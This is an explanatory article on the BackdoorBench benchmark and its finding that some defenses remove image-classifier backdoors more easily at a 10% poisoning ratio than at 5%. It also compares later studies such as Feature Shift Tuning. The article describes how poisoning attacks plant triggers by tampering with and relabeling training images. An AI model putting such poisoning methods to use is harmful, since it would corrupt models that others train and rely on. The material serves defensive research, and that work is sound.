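# BackdoorBench's finding that higher poisoning ratios can make backdoors easier to remove

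## What did BackdoorBench test, and how?

BackdoorBench is a benchmark and software toolkit for studying backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model learns from tampered training data and shows only when a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint overlay, is in the input. In *BackdoorBench* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested how well nine defenses remove backdoors as the attacker tampers with more of the training data. As they expected, more tampering mostly made the backdoor stronger when there was no defense and under some of the defenses. Under several others, the backdoor survived less often when 10% of the training examples carried the trigger than when 5% did.

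### A backdoor in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make an image classifier label any picture as an airplane. The attacker takes 500 training images of frogs, trucks, cats and so on, adds a white three-by-three-pixel square to the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to airplane. Someone else downloads the dataset and trains a classifier on it. Because 99% of the data are intact, the classifier learns what the ten classes look like, but it also learns that a white square in that corner means airplane. It classifies ordinary photographs about as well as any other model, so its owner has little reason to suspect that it will label a frog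 with the white square as an airplane.

This is BadNets, the oldest attack in the benchmark, with the trigger that Wu and colleagues used. Airplane is the target class: the label that the attacker wants every triggered input to receive. The poisoning ratio is the share of all training examples that carry the trigger, 1% in this example. The benchmark covers five ratios:

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned CIFAR-10 images | The same number as a share of one class |
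|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 5% |
| 1% | 500 | 10% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 50% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% |

The right-hand column matters for clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to images already in the target class and change no labels. These attacks cannot poison more images than the target class holds. At a ratio of 10% on CIFAR-10, every training image of an airplane, the target class, carries the trigger. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes with only 500 training images each, so the limit there is 1%.

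### Eight attacks and 8,000 evaluations

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because they thought the field's comparisons were too limited. Researchers who proposed a new attack or defense usually compared it with a few earlier methods, on a few models and datasets. They also made different assumptions about what the attacker could control, and many methods were hard to reproduce. A defense could look strong against the attacks its inventors chose but fail against others, so it was hard to tell how much progress the field had made. Wu and colleagues posted their paper in June 2022 and revised it that October, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it for its datasets and benchmarks track.

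BackdoorBench tested eight attacks, some classic and some recent, and excluded methods with too many steps and settings to reproduce reliably.

| Attack | Trigger | Labels | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small white square | Changed | Training data |
| Blended | Faint overlay of a Hello Kitty picture | Changed | Training data |
| LC ("label consistent") | Visible local pattern, on images that the attacker has also subtly distorted | Unchanged | Training data |
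| SIG | Faint wave pattern across the whole image | Unchanged | Training data |
| LF ("low frequency") | Smooth pattern without sharp edges | Changed | Training data |
| SSBA | Hidden text string, which alters each image differently | Changed | Training data |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each image, from a trained generator | Changed | Training data and training process |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | Changed | Training data and training process |

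LC and SIG are the clean-label attacks. The other six are label-changing attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. Input-aware and WaNet also assume that the attacker runs the training, as might happen when a company pays an outside firm to train its model. With Input-aware, the attacker trains the trigger generator and the classifier together.

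Wu and colleagues paired each of the eight attacks with each of nine defenses and also ran each attack with no defense, which gives 8 × (9 + 1) = 80 combinations. They planned to test every combination at five poisoning ratios, on four datasets and with five network architectures, for a total of 80 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 evaluations. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The architectures were PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161, all convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers before transformers.

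BackdoorBench reports "up to" 8,000 combinations, and some are missing. Clean-label attacks can't reach some poisoning ratios on datasets with many small classes. ANP, one of the pruning defenses, doesn't suit the version of VGG-19 used, so there are no results for that pair.

Some cells also provide little evidence about defenses. To keep the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues trained every model from scratch with a plain recipe, and some of the models performed poorly. Trained on clean CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% accuracy and EfficientNet-B3 only 64.69%. Several attacks failed on EfficientNet-B3 even without a defense, so their low success rates after a defense don't show that the defense worked.

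### How the defenses work

Five of the nine defenses start with a trained model that the defender suspects has a backdoor, plus a small set of clean images. That set is 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, according to Wu and colleagues' *Supplementary Material*. The other four start with the poisoned training set and try to produce a clean model from it.

The simplest defense is fine-tuning (FT). The defender trains the suspect model further on the clean images and hopes that the backdoor fades. In neural attention distillation (NAD), the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the model to serve as a teacher, then fine-tunes the backdoored model while pushing its attention patterns (roughly, which parts of an image it responds to) toward the teacher's.

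Two defenses prune the model by disabling neurons thought to carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning (FP) disables neurons that clean images barely activate, on the theory that the trigger works through them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) makes small, deliberately harmful changes to neurons' weights and disables the neurons most sensitive to them, because backdoor neurons tend to be more sensitive to such changes than the rest.

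Neural Cleanse (NC) tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that makes the model classify images of other classes as a single class. If it finds one, NC flags the model as backdoored and repairs it, partly by fine-tuning on the clean images. If it finds none, it leaves the model unchanged, so NC tends to work well or not at all. For example, against Blended at a 10% poisoning ratio, all of the benchmark's measurements for PreAct-ResNet18 are identical before and after NC.

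Activation clustering (AC) and spectral signatures (Spectral) try to find and discard poisoned training examples. Both examine how a model trained on the poisoned data internally represents the images of each class. AC splits the representations into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poison, while Spectral looks for examples that differ statistically from the rest of their class. The defender then trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data. AC's rule is weak at the highest poisoning ratios, where a label-changing attack puts about as many poisoned images into the airplane class as there are real airplanes, so cluster size becomes a poor guide to which cluster is poisoned.

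The last two defenses change the training itself. Models usually learn a trigger faster than they learn real image content, so anti-backdoor learning (ABL) isolates the training examples whose loss (the measure of error that training reduces) drops fastest in the early rounds. It then trains the model to get those examples wrong. Decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD) first trains most of the network without labels, so that false labels cannot teach it to group the poisoned images together. It then trains a classifier on top and treats the examples with high loss as suspect, discarding their labels but keeping the images for a final round of training.

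Wu and colleagues kept the settings for each of these methods fixed across datasets, architectures and poisoning ratios. They used the settings recommended by a method's inventors where there were any, and otherwise looked for values that roughly reproduced the published results. This was reasonable, since a real defender does not know the ratio and cannot tune for it. But a change in the results from one ratio to the next can then come from the backdoor or from how well a fixed setting fits that ratio. For example, ABL always isolates 1% of the training data, which is 500 CIFAR-10 images. At a ratio of 0.1%, only 50 images are poisoned, so at least 450 of the isolated images must be clean. At 10%, 5,000 images are poisoned, so ABL can isolate at most a tenth of them.

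### What counts as removing a backdoor

The benchmark reports three percentages for every model. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to their true class, so that a frog with a white square counts if the answer is "frog". No single answer can be both the target class and the true class, and therefore

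ASR + robust accuracy ≤ 1.

The difference from 1 is the share of triggered images that the model assigned to neither the attacker's target class nor the correct class.

The share of triggered images assigned to neither the target class nor the correct class can be very large. Two results on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, both at a 10% poisoning ratio, illustrate the difference. Fine-tuning cut the ASR of BadNets from 95.03% to 1.48% and raised robust accuracy to 89.39%, so the model classified most triggered images correctly again. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR of LC even further, from 99.92% to 0.44%, but robust accuracy was only 13.32%. The model rarely classified triggered images as airplanes, the attacker's target class, but it put about 86% of them in other wrong classes. Clean accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the same model classified 89.53% of ordinary test images correctly.

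ASR can also mislead when a defense ruins the model. After DBD, the VGG-19 model that SIG had poisoned at 10% had an ASR of zero and a clean accuracy of 10%, which is what a model gets on CIFAR-10 if it gives every image the same label. The BadNets model had the same clean accuracy after DBD but an ASR of 100%, presumably because it labeled every image "airplane", the attack's target. Neither ASR shows whether the defense removed the backdoor. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that DBD was unstable on VGG-19 and left that combination out of their analysis.

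BackdoorBench compares poisoning ratios using only attack success rate (ASR), so "removal" here means that the trigger rarely produces the target class after the defense. The model may still fail to classify a triggered image of a frog as a frog.

### The extended version

Wu, Chen and colleagues' extended *BackdoorBench* (2024) enlarged the toolkit to 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Its experiments test 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses, at the same five poisoning ratios and on the same four datasets. The team kept PreAct-ResNet18, added batch normalization to VGG-19, and replaced the other three architectures with ConvNeXt-tiny and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They report 11,492 evaluations, about three quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations (12 attacks × 16 defenses × 5 ratios × 4 datasets × 4 architectures). The journal version appeared in the *International Journal of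 Computer Vision* in August 2025.

The extended version also has two new scores, each of which rolls the benefit and the cost of a defense into one number between 0 and 1. The defense effectiveness rate (DER) rewards a fall in ASR and penalizes a fall in clean accuracy:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

The robust improvement rate (RIR) has the same form, but replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. Both formulas count a change as zero if it goes in the opposite direction from the one its term measures. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5 on either.

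The two results from 2022 show how much DER and RIR can differ. Fine-pruning against LC would get a DER of 0.997, close to perfect, but an RIR of only 0.566. Fine-tuning against BadNets would get a DER of 0.961 and an RIR of 0.917. Fine-pruning therefore ranks first by DER but a distant second by RIR, which is probably the better guide for anyone who has to use the repaired model.

Other researchers still build on the toolkit. For example, *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) uses it in its experiments. To study the effect of the poisoning ratio, the extended paper returned to attack success rate (ASR) and again tested PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the pairing that had produced the surprising result in 2022.

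## What happened as the poisoning ratio rose, and why?

On PreAct-ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 and no defense, all eight attacks grew stronger with each increase in the poisoning ratio from 0.1% to 10%. The attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, for example, rose from 1.23% to 95.03%, and at 10% every attack had an ASR of about 90% or more.

Fine-tuning changed the pattern. This table gives the ASR (%) that remained after fine-tuning, from the full results in Wu and colleagues' supplement:

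| Attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.20 | 4.94 | 10.36 | 4.49 | 1.48 |
| Blended | 52.60 | 90.68 | 91.96 | 98.78 | 96.11 |
| LC | 4.21 | 10.82 | 87.16 | 96.34 | 11.34 |
| SIG | 38.99 | 81.77 | 88.17 | 96.42 | 2.37 |
| LF | 9.63 | 69.64 | 82.54 | 93.62 | 78.44 |
| SSBA | 1.41 | 27.97 | 61.32 | 87.46 | 74.79 |
| Input-aware | 56.61 | 75.64 | 77.68 | 89.34 | 1.72 |
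| WaNet | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 31.32 | 17.10 |

All eight attacks did worse at 10% than at 5%. LC, SIG and Input-aware each lost more than 80 points, but Blended lost less than three, and LF and SSBA still worked on about three quarters of triggered images. An attacker who expected fine-tuning would have done best with 5% in most cases. However, the benchmark has no ratio between 5% and 10%, so the most effective ratio could be anywhere around that range.

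The other defenses had sharp drops too, though not always for the same attacks. This table lists the large changes in ASR between 5% and 10%:

| Defense | Fell by more than 50 points | Rose by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| FT | LC, SIG, Input-aware | None |
| FP | LC, SIG, Input-aware | BadNets |
| NAD | LC, SIG, Input-aware | None |
| NC | LF, Input-aware, WaNet | None |
| ABL | LC, LF, WaNet | None |
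| ANP | None | None |
| AC | None | None |
| Spectral | None | BadNets |
| DBD | None | LF, SSBA |

NC's drops occurred because it found triggers at a poisoning ratio of 10% that it had missed at 5%. It left the LF, Input-aware and WaNet models essentially unchanged at 5% and repaired all three at 10%. ANP has no large drop in the table because it had already brought every attack's ASR below 12% at a ratio of 5%. Its drops came at lower ratios. Against SIG, for example, ASR fell from 23.63% at a ratio of 1% to 0.21% at 5%.

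### How the extended version groups the defenses

Wu and colleagues added several defenses in the extended version and sorted all the defenses by the shape of their ASR curves. Among the additions, CLP, EP and BNP prune neurons but differ in how they select them, and CLP needs no data. D-BR and D-ST look for training images whose internal representations are unusually sensitive to changes in the image. I-BAU generates adversarial images, which may resemble triggered ones, and trains the model to stop responding to them.

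| ASR as the ratio rises | Defenses | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rises | AC, Spectral, D-BR, D-ST, DBD | Filtering misses more poisoned examples |
| Mostly rises | CLP | More neurons carry the backdoor, so pruning them costs more accuracy |
| Rises, then falls sharply | FT, FP, NAD, NC | Fine-tuning changes the model more |
| Mostly low throughout | ANP, I-BAU | A stronger backdoor is easier to locate |
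| Varies with the attack | EP, BNP | The activation patterns they rely on vary with ratio and trigger |

They discuss ABL separately, because it isolates poisoned examples more accurately at high ratios.

The grouping describes typical curves, with exceptions. FP belongs to the group whose curves rise and then fall, but BadNets had a much higher ASR against it at a 10% ratio (57.13%) than at 5% (17.47%). DBD kept LF's ASR to 15.67% at 5% but failed at 10%, where the ASR was 99.70%. The model DBD produced at 10% also had a clean accuracy of only 50.98%.

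### Why filtering did not get easier

In 2022, Wu and colleagues explained the drops in general terms by saying that a higher ratio highlights the difference between poisoned and clean examples, which a defense can use. This explanation is incomplete, because most of the sample filtering defenses did worse, even though they work by finding that difference and so should have gained the most. Under AC, seven of the eight attacks had a higher ASR at 10% than at 5%.

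A likely reason is that a filter has to catch almost all the poisoned images. The Blended attack reached an ASR of 56.11% with only 50 poisoned images and 93.30% with 250. To leave no more than 50 in the training set, a filter must catch 80% of them at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, but 99% at 10%. So a filter could become somewhat more accurate as the ratio rises and still leave a working backdoor.

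Fixed settings make this worse. The benchmark sets Spectral's cutoff at the 85th percentile. If that means discarding the most unusual 15% of each class, then at a ratio of 10% Spectral discards 1,500 of the 10,000 images labeled "airplane" in a label-changing attack. At least 3,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images stay in the training set, however well Spectral ranks them. The cutoff can't explain all of Spectral's failures, though. At a ratio of 1%, Spectral could discard all 500 poisoned images with the same cutoff, but BadNets still had an ASR of 74.20%, almost the same as with no defense.

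Some methods for repairing or retraining a model worked better against some attacks at a 10% poisoning ratio than at 5%, but the results don't support a broad claim that more poison is easier to detect.

### Fine-tuning and the missing airplanes

To explain the drop under fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues examined LC. Fine-tuning changed the average activation of the network's neurons on poisoned images much more at a 10% poisoning ratio than at 5%. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean tuning images correctly at the 5% ratio and 92% at the 10% ratio.

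Wu and colleagues reason that training changes a model when the model makes errors. A model that already gets 99% of the tuning images right has little to correct, so fine-tuning would barely move its weights and the backdoor would survive. One that gets 92% right has more to correct, so its weights would move further and disrupt the backdoor. In 2022 they wrote that they believed this was the reason, while the extended version calls it a possible reason.

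The model fit clean images worse at 10% because LC, a clean-label attack, poisons only images from the target class, and at 10% it poisons all of them. The model therefore never trains on an ordinary airplane. It can learn to call something an airplane only when the trigger is there, and nothing in training penalizes it for getting ordinary airplanes wrong. At 5%, 2,500 airplanes are still clean.

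The two accuracy figures fit this account. Suppose that the tuning data have equal numbers of each class and that the model still gets 99% of the other nine classes right. The accuracy on airplanes, *a*, is then

(9 × 99% + *a*) / 10 = 92%, so *a* = 29%.

This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues do not break the 92% down by class. Their results on the test set point the same way, however. The undefended LC model's clean accuracy fell from 93.29% at a ratio of 5% to 84.59% at 10%. If the other nine classes kept an average of 93.29%, the model classified only about 6% of ordinary test airplanes correctly. The same calculation gives about 2% for SIG, the other clean-label attack. (Accuracy on the tuning airplanes may be higher because the model had trained on triggered copies of the same photographs. An accuracy of 99%, well above the test accuracy, suggests that the tuning images do overlap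 with the training set.)

None of the six label-changing attacks had a comparable loss, with clean accuracy falling by at most 1.32 points when the poisoning ratio rose from 5% to 10%. These attacks take their poisoned images from the nine classes other than airplane, so at 10% the model still trains on all 5,000 clean airplane images and an average of about 4,400 clean images from each other class. The worse fit that Wu and colleagues measured for LC therefore probably comes from removing every clean example of one class rather than from a high poisoning ratio in general.

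Fine-tuning then reintroduces those examples. A balanced tuning set of 2,500 images would include 250 ordinary airplanes, most of which the model would misclassify until fine-tuning corrected it. Fine-tuning raised the LC model's clean accuracy from 84.59% to 90.83%. At a ratio of 5%, where no class was missing, it lowered clean accuracy slightly.

This explains well why fine-tuning changes the LC and SIG models so much at 10%, but it less clearly explains why the backdoor is removed. Clean airplane images teach the model to recognize airplanes without the trigger, but not to classify a frog with the trigger as a frog. SIG on VGG-19 shows that a model can learn the first without the second. There, too, clean accuracy was much lower at 10% than at 5%, and fine-tuning raised it from 81.69% to 86.89%. But the ASR after fine-tuning was 98.16%, higher than the 88.24% at 5%.

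Neither explanation easily accounts for Input-aware. It changes labels, so it leaves the clean airplanes in place, and its undefended clean accuracy fell by less than a point between 5% and 10%. Yet its ASR after fine-tuning fell from 89.34% to 1.72%, and on VGG-19 from 67.67% to 13.39%. Wu and colleagues offer no separate explanation for this attack. The ratio may affect Input-aware differently because its trigger is learned along with the classifier, but the benchmark does not test this.

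It is hard to tell from the other datasets how much of the pattern comes from using up the target class. Clean-label attacks run out of target-class images at a ratio of 1% on CIFAR-100, 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet and, for a class of average size, about 2.3% on GTSRB. CIFAR-10 is therefore the only one of the four datasets where a clean-label attack on an average-sized class can reach 5% or 10%, and at 10% it poisons every image in the class. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a figure caption that clean-label attacks may not work at high ratios because the target class has too few images, but they don't describe a workaround, such as poisoning a whole class and counting that as 5%.

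A better test would keep the number of clean airplane images fixed while varying the number of poisoned images, or report accuracy on the target class separately.

### Anti-backdoor learning and the first 500 images

ABL works only if most of the 500 training images it isolates, those whose loss drops fastest, are poisoned. Wu and colleagues again used LC as their example. None of the isolated images was poisoned at a ratio of 5%, but all 500 were at 10%, and ASR after the defense fell from 99.37% to zero.

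The result at 5% is worse than chance, because 500 images picked at random would have included about 25 poisoned ones. LC's poisoned airplanes must have been slower to learn than many ordinary images, perhaps because the attacker had distorted them to make their content hard to recognize. At 10% every airplane carries the trigger, so this example also involves a class with no clean images. The trigger then perfectly predicts whether an image is labeled airplane, and the model may learn it sooner as a result.

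Of the three explanations, the one for ABL has the broadest support, which includes evidence from label-changing attacks. With ABL, the ASR fell from 98.02% to 0.21% for LF and from 95.20% to zero for WaNet. Neither attack removes the clean airplanes. In the extended version, Wu and colleagues also found that the training loss on poisoned images generally fell faster at higher ratios. BadNets was an exception, because the model learned its poisoned images more slowly than clean ones.

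ABL and the filtering defenses went in opposite directions partly because ABL doesn't need to find all the poisoned images. It only needs a set that contains few clean ones, and such a set is easier to collect when more of the data is poisoned. At a 10% poisoning ratio, ABL can isolate at most a tenth of the poisoned images, which would be far too few for a filter.

ABL did not always work at a 10% poisoning ratio, and Input-aware still had an ASR of 90.16%. Even where ABL removed the backdoor, the model could be poor, with clean accuracy of 71.84% for LC and 57.80% for SIG. ABL works from the poisoned training set, so unlike fine-tuning, it has no clean airplane images with which to restore the missing class.

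### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and colleagues tested ANP against the SIG attack. They report that ANP, using a fixed threshold of 0.2 to decide which neurons were sensitive enough to disable, pruned 328 neurons at a poisoning ratio of 5% and 466 at 10%. They argue that a higher ratio leads ANP to prune more neurons, which may lower the ASR. In their plots of the network's internal representations after pruning, the poisoned images still formed a cluster at 5% but had scattered at 10%.

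This is the weakest of the three explanations because SIG's ASR after ANP was already 0.21% at a poisoning ratio of 5% and could fall little further. It was 0.01% at 10%. The cluster at 5% shows that the network still represented poisoned images as similar to one another, but it hardly ever labeled them as airplanes. The extra pruning at 10% didn't help the model classify them correctly, as robust accuracy was 49.61% at 5% and 48.80% at 10%. The large drop in ASR was between 1% and 5%, and Wu and colleagues give no neuron counts for 1%.

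It is also unclear which rule determined how many neurons were pruned. In the supplement, Wu and colleagues say they set the number by how much clean accuracy the model could lose, up to a relative limit of 10%. Their separate test of ANP's threshold suggests that the main results do not all use a threshold of 0.2. For BadNets at a 10% poisoning ratio, a threshold of 0.2 left an ASR of 8.09%, while the main results give 0.73% for what appears to be the same backdoored model. If the accuracy limit did determine the number, the increase from 328 to 466 pruned neurons may partly reflect how many neurons each network could lose before reaching that limit.

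### Repeat runs, other networks and low ratios

Wu and colleagues reran the evaluations behind these curves with five random seeds. The trends were almost the same and most of the variation was small, so the drops were not caused by one unusual training run. The exceptions were ABL, which varied widely at low ratios because it did not reliably isolate poisoned images, and NC, which found the trigger in some runs and missed it in others. NC's three large drops in the main results therefore deserve less weight than those under FT and NAD. But repeating the runs cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having no clean airplane images, since a clean-label attack at 10% poisons the whole class every time.

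Sharp drops also appeared on the other architectures, but not always for the same pairs of attack and defense. Under NAD, the ASR of BadNets fell from 74.51% to 38.17% on VGG-19 between ratios of 5% and 10%, and from 27.41% to 4.57% on MobileNetV3-Large, but rose from 18.31% to 68.73% on DenseNet-161. For the other datasets, Wu and colleagues plot results at ratios of 5% and 10% but show no curves across all five ratios. They write that, across all four datasets, some defenses perform better at the higher ratio because the sum of ASR and robust accuracy is closer to 100%. That sum can also be close to 100% when a backdoor survives, so it is weak evidence of removal. The supplement includes a small test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at a ratio of 0.1%. Wu and colleagues went no higher because they did not want the poisoned images to greatly outnumber the clean images of the target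 class.

At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, some attacks did not implant a working backdoor, so there was nothing for a defense to remove. Their undefended ASR was 1.23% for BadNets, 1.62% for SSBA, 0.78% for WaNet and 4.67% for LC. Wu and colleagues call attacks at low ratios "weak" and list defending against them as an open problem. Some of the backdoors that did form at 0.1% were hard to remove. Fine-tuning reduced Blended's ASR only from 56.11% to 52.60%, and Input-aware's rose from 47.32% to 56.61%. After fine-tuning, most attacks had a lower ASR at 0.1% than at 5%, partly because many were weaker to begin with, so the drop at 10% does not mean that removal gets steadily harder as the ratio falls.

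The benchmark also didn't measure how the ratio affects an attack's stealth. In the extended version, Wu and colleagues compared the image quality of poisoned and clean pictures, which tests whether a trigger is visible in a single image but not whether someone checking the dataset would notice 5,000 such images more readily than 50. With the clean-label attacks at 10%, an owner who tested the model on ordinary photographs would find that it had almost stopped recognizing airplanes, which would reveal the attack.

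## Do other studies of image classifiers find the same?

The closest support comes from *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023), which found that fine-tuning removed most backdoors at poisoning ratios of 10% or higher but mostly failed at lower ones. A much larger comparison from 2024 found that the ratio made little difference to most defenses. Newer work on detecting backdoored models and poisoned data offers some evidence for BackdoorBench's finding and some against it.

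### Fine-tuning at low and high ratios

Min and colleagues used the BackdoorBench toolkit to attack ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC. They tested poisoning ratios of 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, but LC cannot go above 10% because it poisons only airplane images, which make up 10% of the training set. The defender had 1,000 clean images that the attacked model had not seen in training.

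They tried repairing the network both with ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network, and with linear probing, which retrains only the last layer. That layer turns the features computed by the rest of the network into a class label. They tried three learning rates for each method and focused on results where clean accuracy stayed near 92%.

Fine-tuning and linear probing both worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA at poisoning ratios of 10% and 20%, and against LC at 5% and 10%. Linear probing brought every ASR in those cases below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At lower ratios, both methods mostly failed. At 1%, fine-tuning reduced BadNets' ASR only from 100% to 99.83%, and Blended's from 98.12% to 82.36%. SSBA was an exception at 0.5%, where its backdoor was fairly weak to begin with. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern with two larger networks,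 ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on the GTSRB traffic signs.

BadNets, Blended and SSBA all leave the clean airplanes in the training set, so a lack of clean target-class images can't explain why fine-tuning started to work against these three attacks.

The share of target-class images that carry the trigger may also matter. For all four attacks, fine-tuning began to work at the first tested ratio where about half the images labeled "airplane", the target class, had the trigger. That ratio was 5% for LC and 10% for the label-changing attacks, which put the trigger on only about a third of those images at 5%. This is only an inference from a few widely spaced ratios, and it doesn't fit BackdoorBench's results, where LC survived fine-tuning at 5%.

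The two studies disagree about other attacks too. At a ratio of 10%, fine-tuning removed Blended in Min and colleagues' study but not in BackdoorBench. At 1%, it barely affected BadNets in Min and colleagues' study but greatly weakened it in BackdoorBench, probably partly because Min and colleagues used a checkerboard patch as the trigger instead of a white square. Without a defense, the checkerboard worked on every triggered image even at 0.5%, while the white square worked on only about three quarters of them at 1%. Both studies found that fine-tuning worked better at 10% than at 5%, but against different backdoors.

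### Do triggered images separate from clean ones?

Min and colleagues think the difference comes from the features the network learns. At a high ratio, they argue, the network represents triggered images separately from real airplanes, and the last layer happens to give both the same label, so retraining that layer can break the link between the trigger and the label. At a low ratio, the network represents triggered images much as it represents airplanes, so changing the last layer alone cannot separate them.

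Their direct evidence is a pair of t-SNE plots for Blended. t-SNE maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions, keeping close neighbors together where possible. At a 10% poisoning ratio, the triggered images form their own cluster, while at 1% they mix with the airplane images.

This is weak evidence by itself. t-SNE distorts distances, so points that overlap in a plot may be easy to separate in the original space. The plots cover one attack at two ratios, and neither ratio is 5%, where fine-tuning still failed against Blended. A plot by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also looks different, with BadNets images heavily mixed with clean ones in a ResNet-18 without pretraining. Their default ratio is 10%, and if they used it for this plot, Min and colleagues' account would predict separation.

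The success of linear probing at 10% is better evidence because linear probing doesn't change the features. If it stops triggered images from being labeled "airplane" while real airplanes keep their label, the features must already have distinguished the two. Its failure at 1% is less informative because the clean tuning images contain no triggers, so tuning doesn't train the last layer to separate triggered images from airplanes, even if the features would allow it.

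Separation also doesn't fully explain why the backdoor disappears at 10%. Linear probing trains the last layer on clean images, which changes only the weights attached to features those images activate. If the trigger activated entirely separate features, their weights would hardly change, and the backdoor should survive.

Min and colleagues also tested their account by forcing the features to change. In one version, they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and trained the rest of the network. In another, they replaced the last layer and trained everything. At poisoning ratios of 0.5% and 1%, the average ASR was 74.36% after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.60% with the new layer unfrozen, and 15.11% with it frozen. Replacing the last layer therefore helped, but freezing it so that only the features could change helped more. However, the frozen version lowered average clean accuracy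 from 94.68% to 91.81%.

### Feature Shift Tuning

Feature Shift Tuning is Min and colleagues' attempt to get the same effect at a lower cost. Let *w*₀ be the weights of the backdoored model's last layer, *w* the new weights, and θ the weights of the rest of the network. The method looks for the θ and *w* that minimize

classification loss(θ, *w*) + α⟨*w*, *w*₀⟩, subject to ‖*w*‖ = ‖*w*₀‖.

The defender first replaces only the last layer's weights with random ones. For each batch of clean images, the defender computes the classification loss and adds α times the inner product of the new last-layer weights, *w*, and the old ones, *w*₀. This product is large when the two sets of weights point the same way, so reducing it turns *w* away from *w*₀. The defender updates the whole network and then rescales *w* to the length of *w*₀. Without the rescaling, training could keep lowering the second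 term by making *w* longer. On CIFAR-10, α was 0.2 and training took ten passes through the clean images.

The defender has no triggered images, so it can't directly push their features away from those of the airplanes. It uses the old last layer instead, because that layer links the trigger's features to the target class. Once the new layer's weights point in a different direction, the rest of the network has to change its features to keep classifying clean images correctly.

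This table gives the ASR (%) at a poisoning ratio of 1%:

| Attack | No defense | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | New last layer, all trained | New last layer, frozen | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 16.72 | 3.18 | 0.01 |
| Blended | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 61.23 | 8.50 | 0.19 |
| SSBA | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 21.04 | 5.58 | 0.56 |
| LC | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 89.86 | 64.97 | 0.30 |

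Min and colleagues tested Feature Shift Tuning on CIFAR-10 against attacks with poisoning ratios of 5% and below. It reduced the average ASR across all these attacks to 0.52% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. One of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend, is designed to keep triggered and clean features mixed. It uses a ratio of 0.3% and adds some triggered images with correct labels. Feature Shift Tuning cut its ASR from 83.03% to 1.37%. At ratios of 10%, 20% and 30%, no attack had an ASR above 3.33% after tuning.

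The ratio hardly matters with this defense, so a backdoor planted with 500 images is not always harder to remove than one planted with 5,000. It is harder to remove with ordinary fine-tuning, probably because training on clean images does little to change the features that the backdoor uses. Other defenses in the same experiments showed no steady trend. I-BAU, for example, left SIG with an ASR of 84.97% at a poisoning ratio of 5%, 18.33% at 1% and 37.80% at 0.5%.

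Min and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for any of these repairs.

Zhu and colleagues' defense works during training instead. They add a small second branch to the main network that runs from the input straight to the classifier. This branch tends to learn the trigger first. Extra loss terms push the two branches to learn different things, and the defender deletes the small one after training. At a 10% poisoning ratio on CIFAR-10, the defense left an average ASR of 0.48% over five attacks. They report that it also holds up at other ratios. In their main comparison, also at 10%, two defenses that rely on fine-tuning were less reliable, with average ASRs over ten attacks of 14.15% for NAD and 20.81% for fine-pruning.

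### A larger comparison finds little effect

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence against a general pattern. They ran 122,236 experiments with a modified version of the BackdoorBench toolkit, testing 16 defenses against eight attacks at poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%. The experiments used three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and four of the original benchmark's architectures. The researchers gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten different random selections.

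They write that, unlike in BackdoorBench, the poisoning ratio "does not significantly affect the performance of most approaches". They base this on box plots that pool the results at each ratio. The type of attack, the dataset and the number of clean images mattered more.

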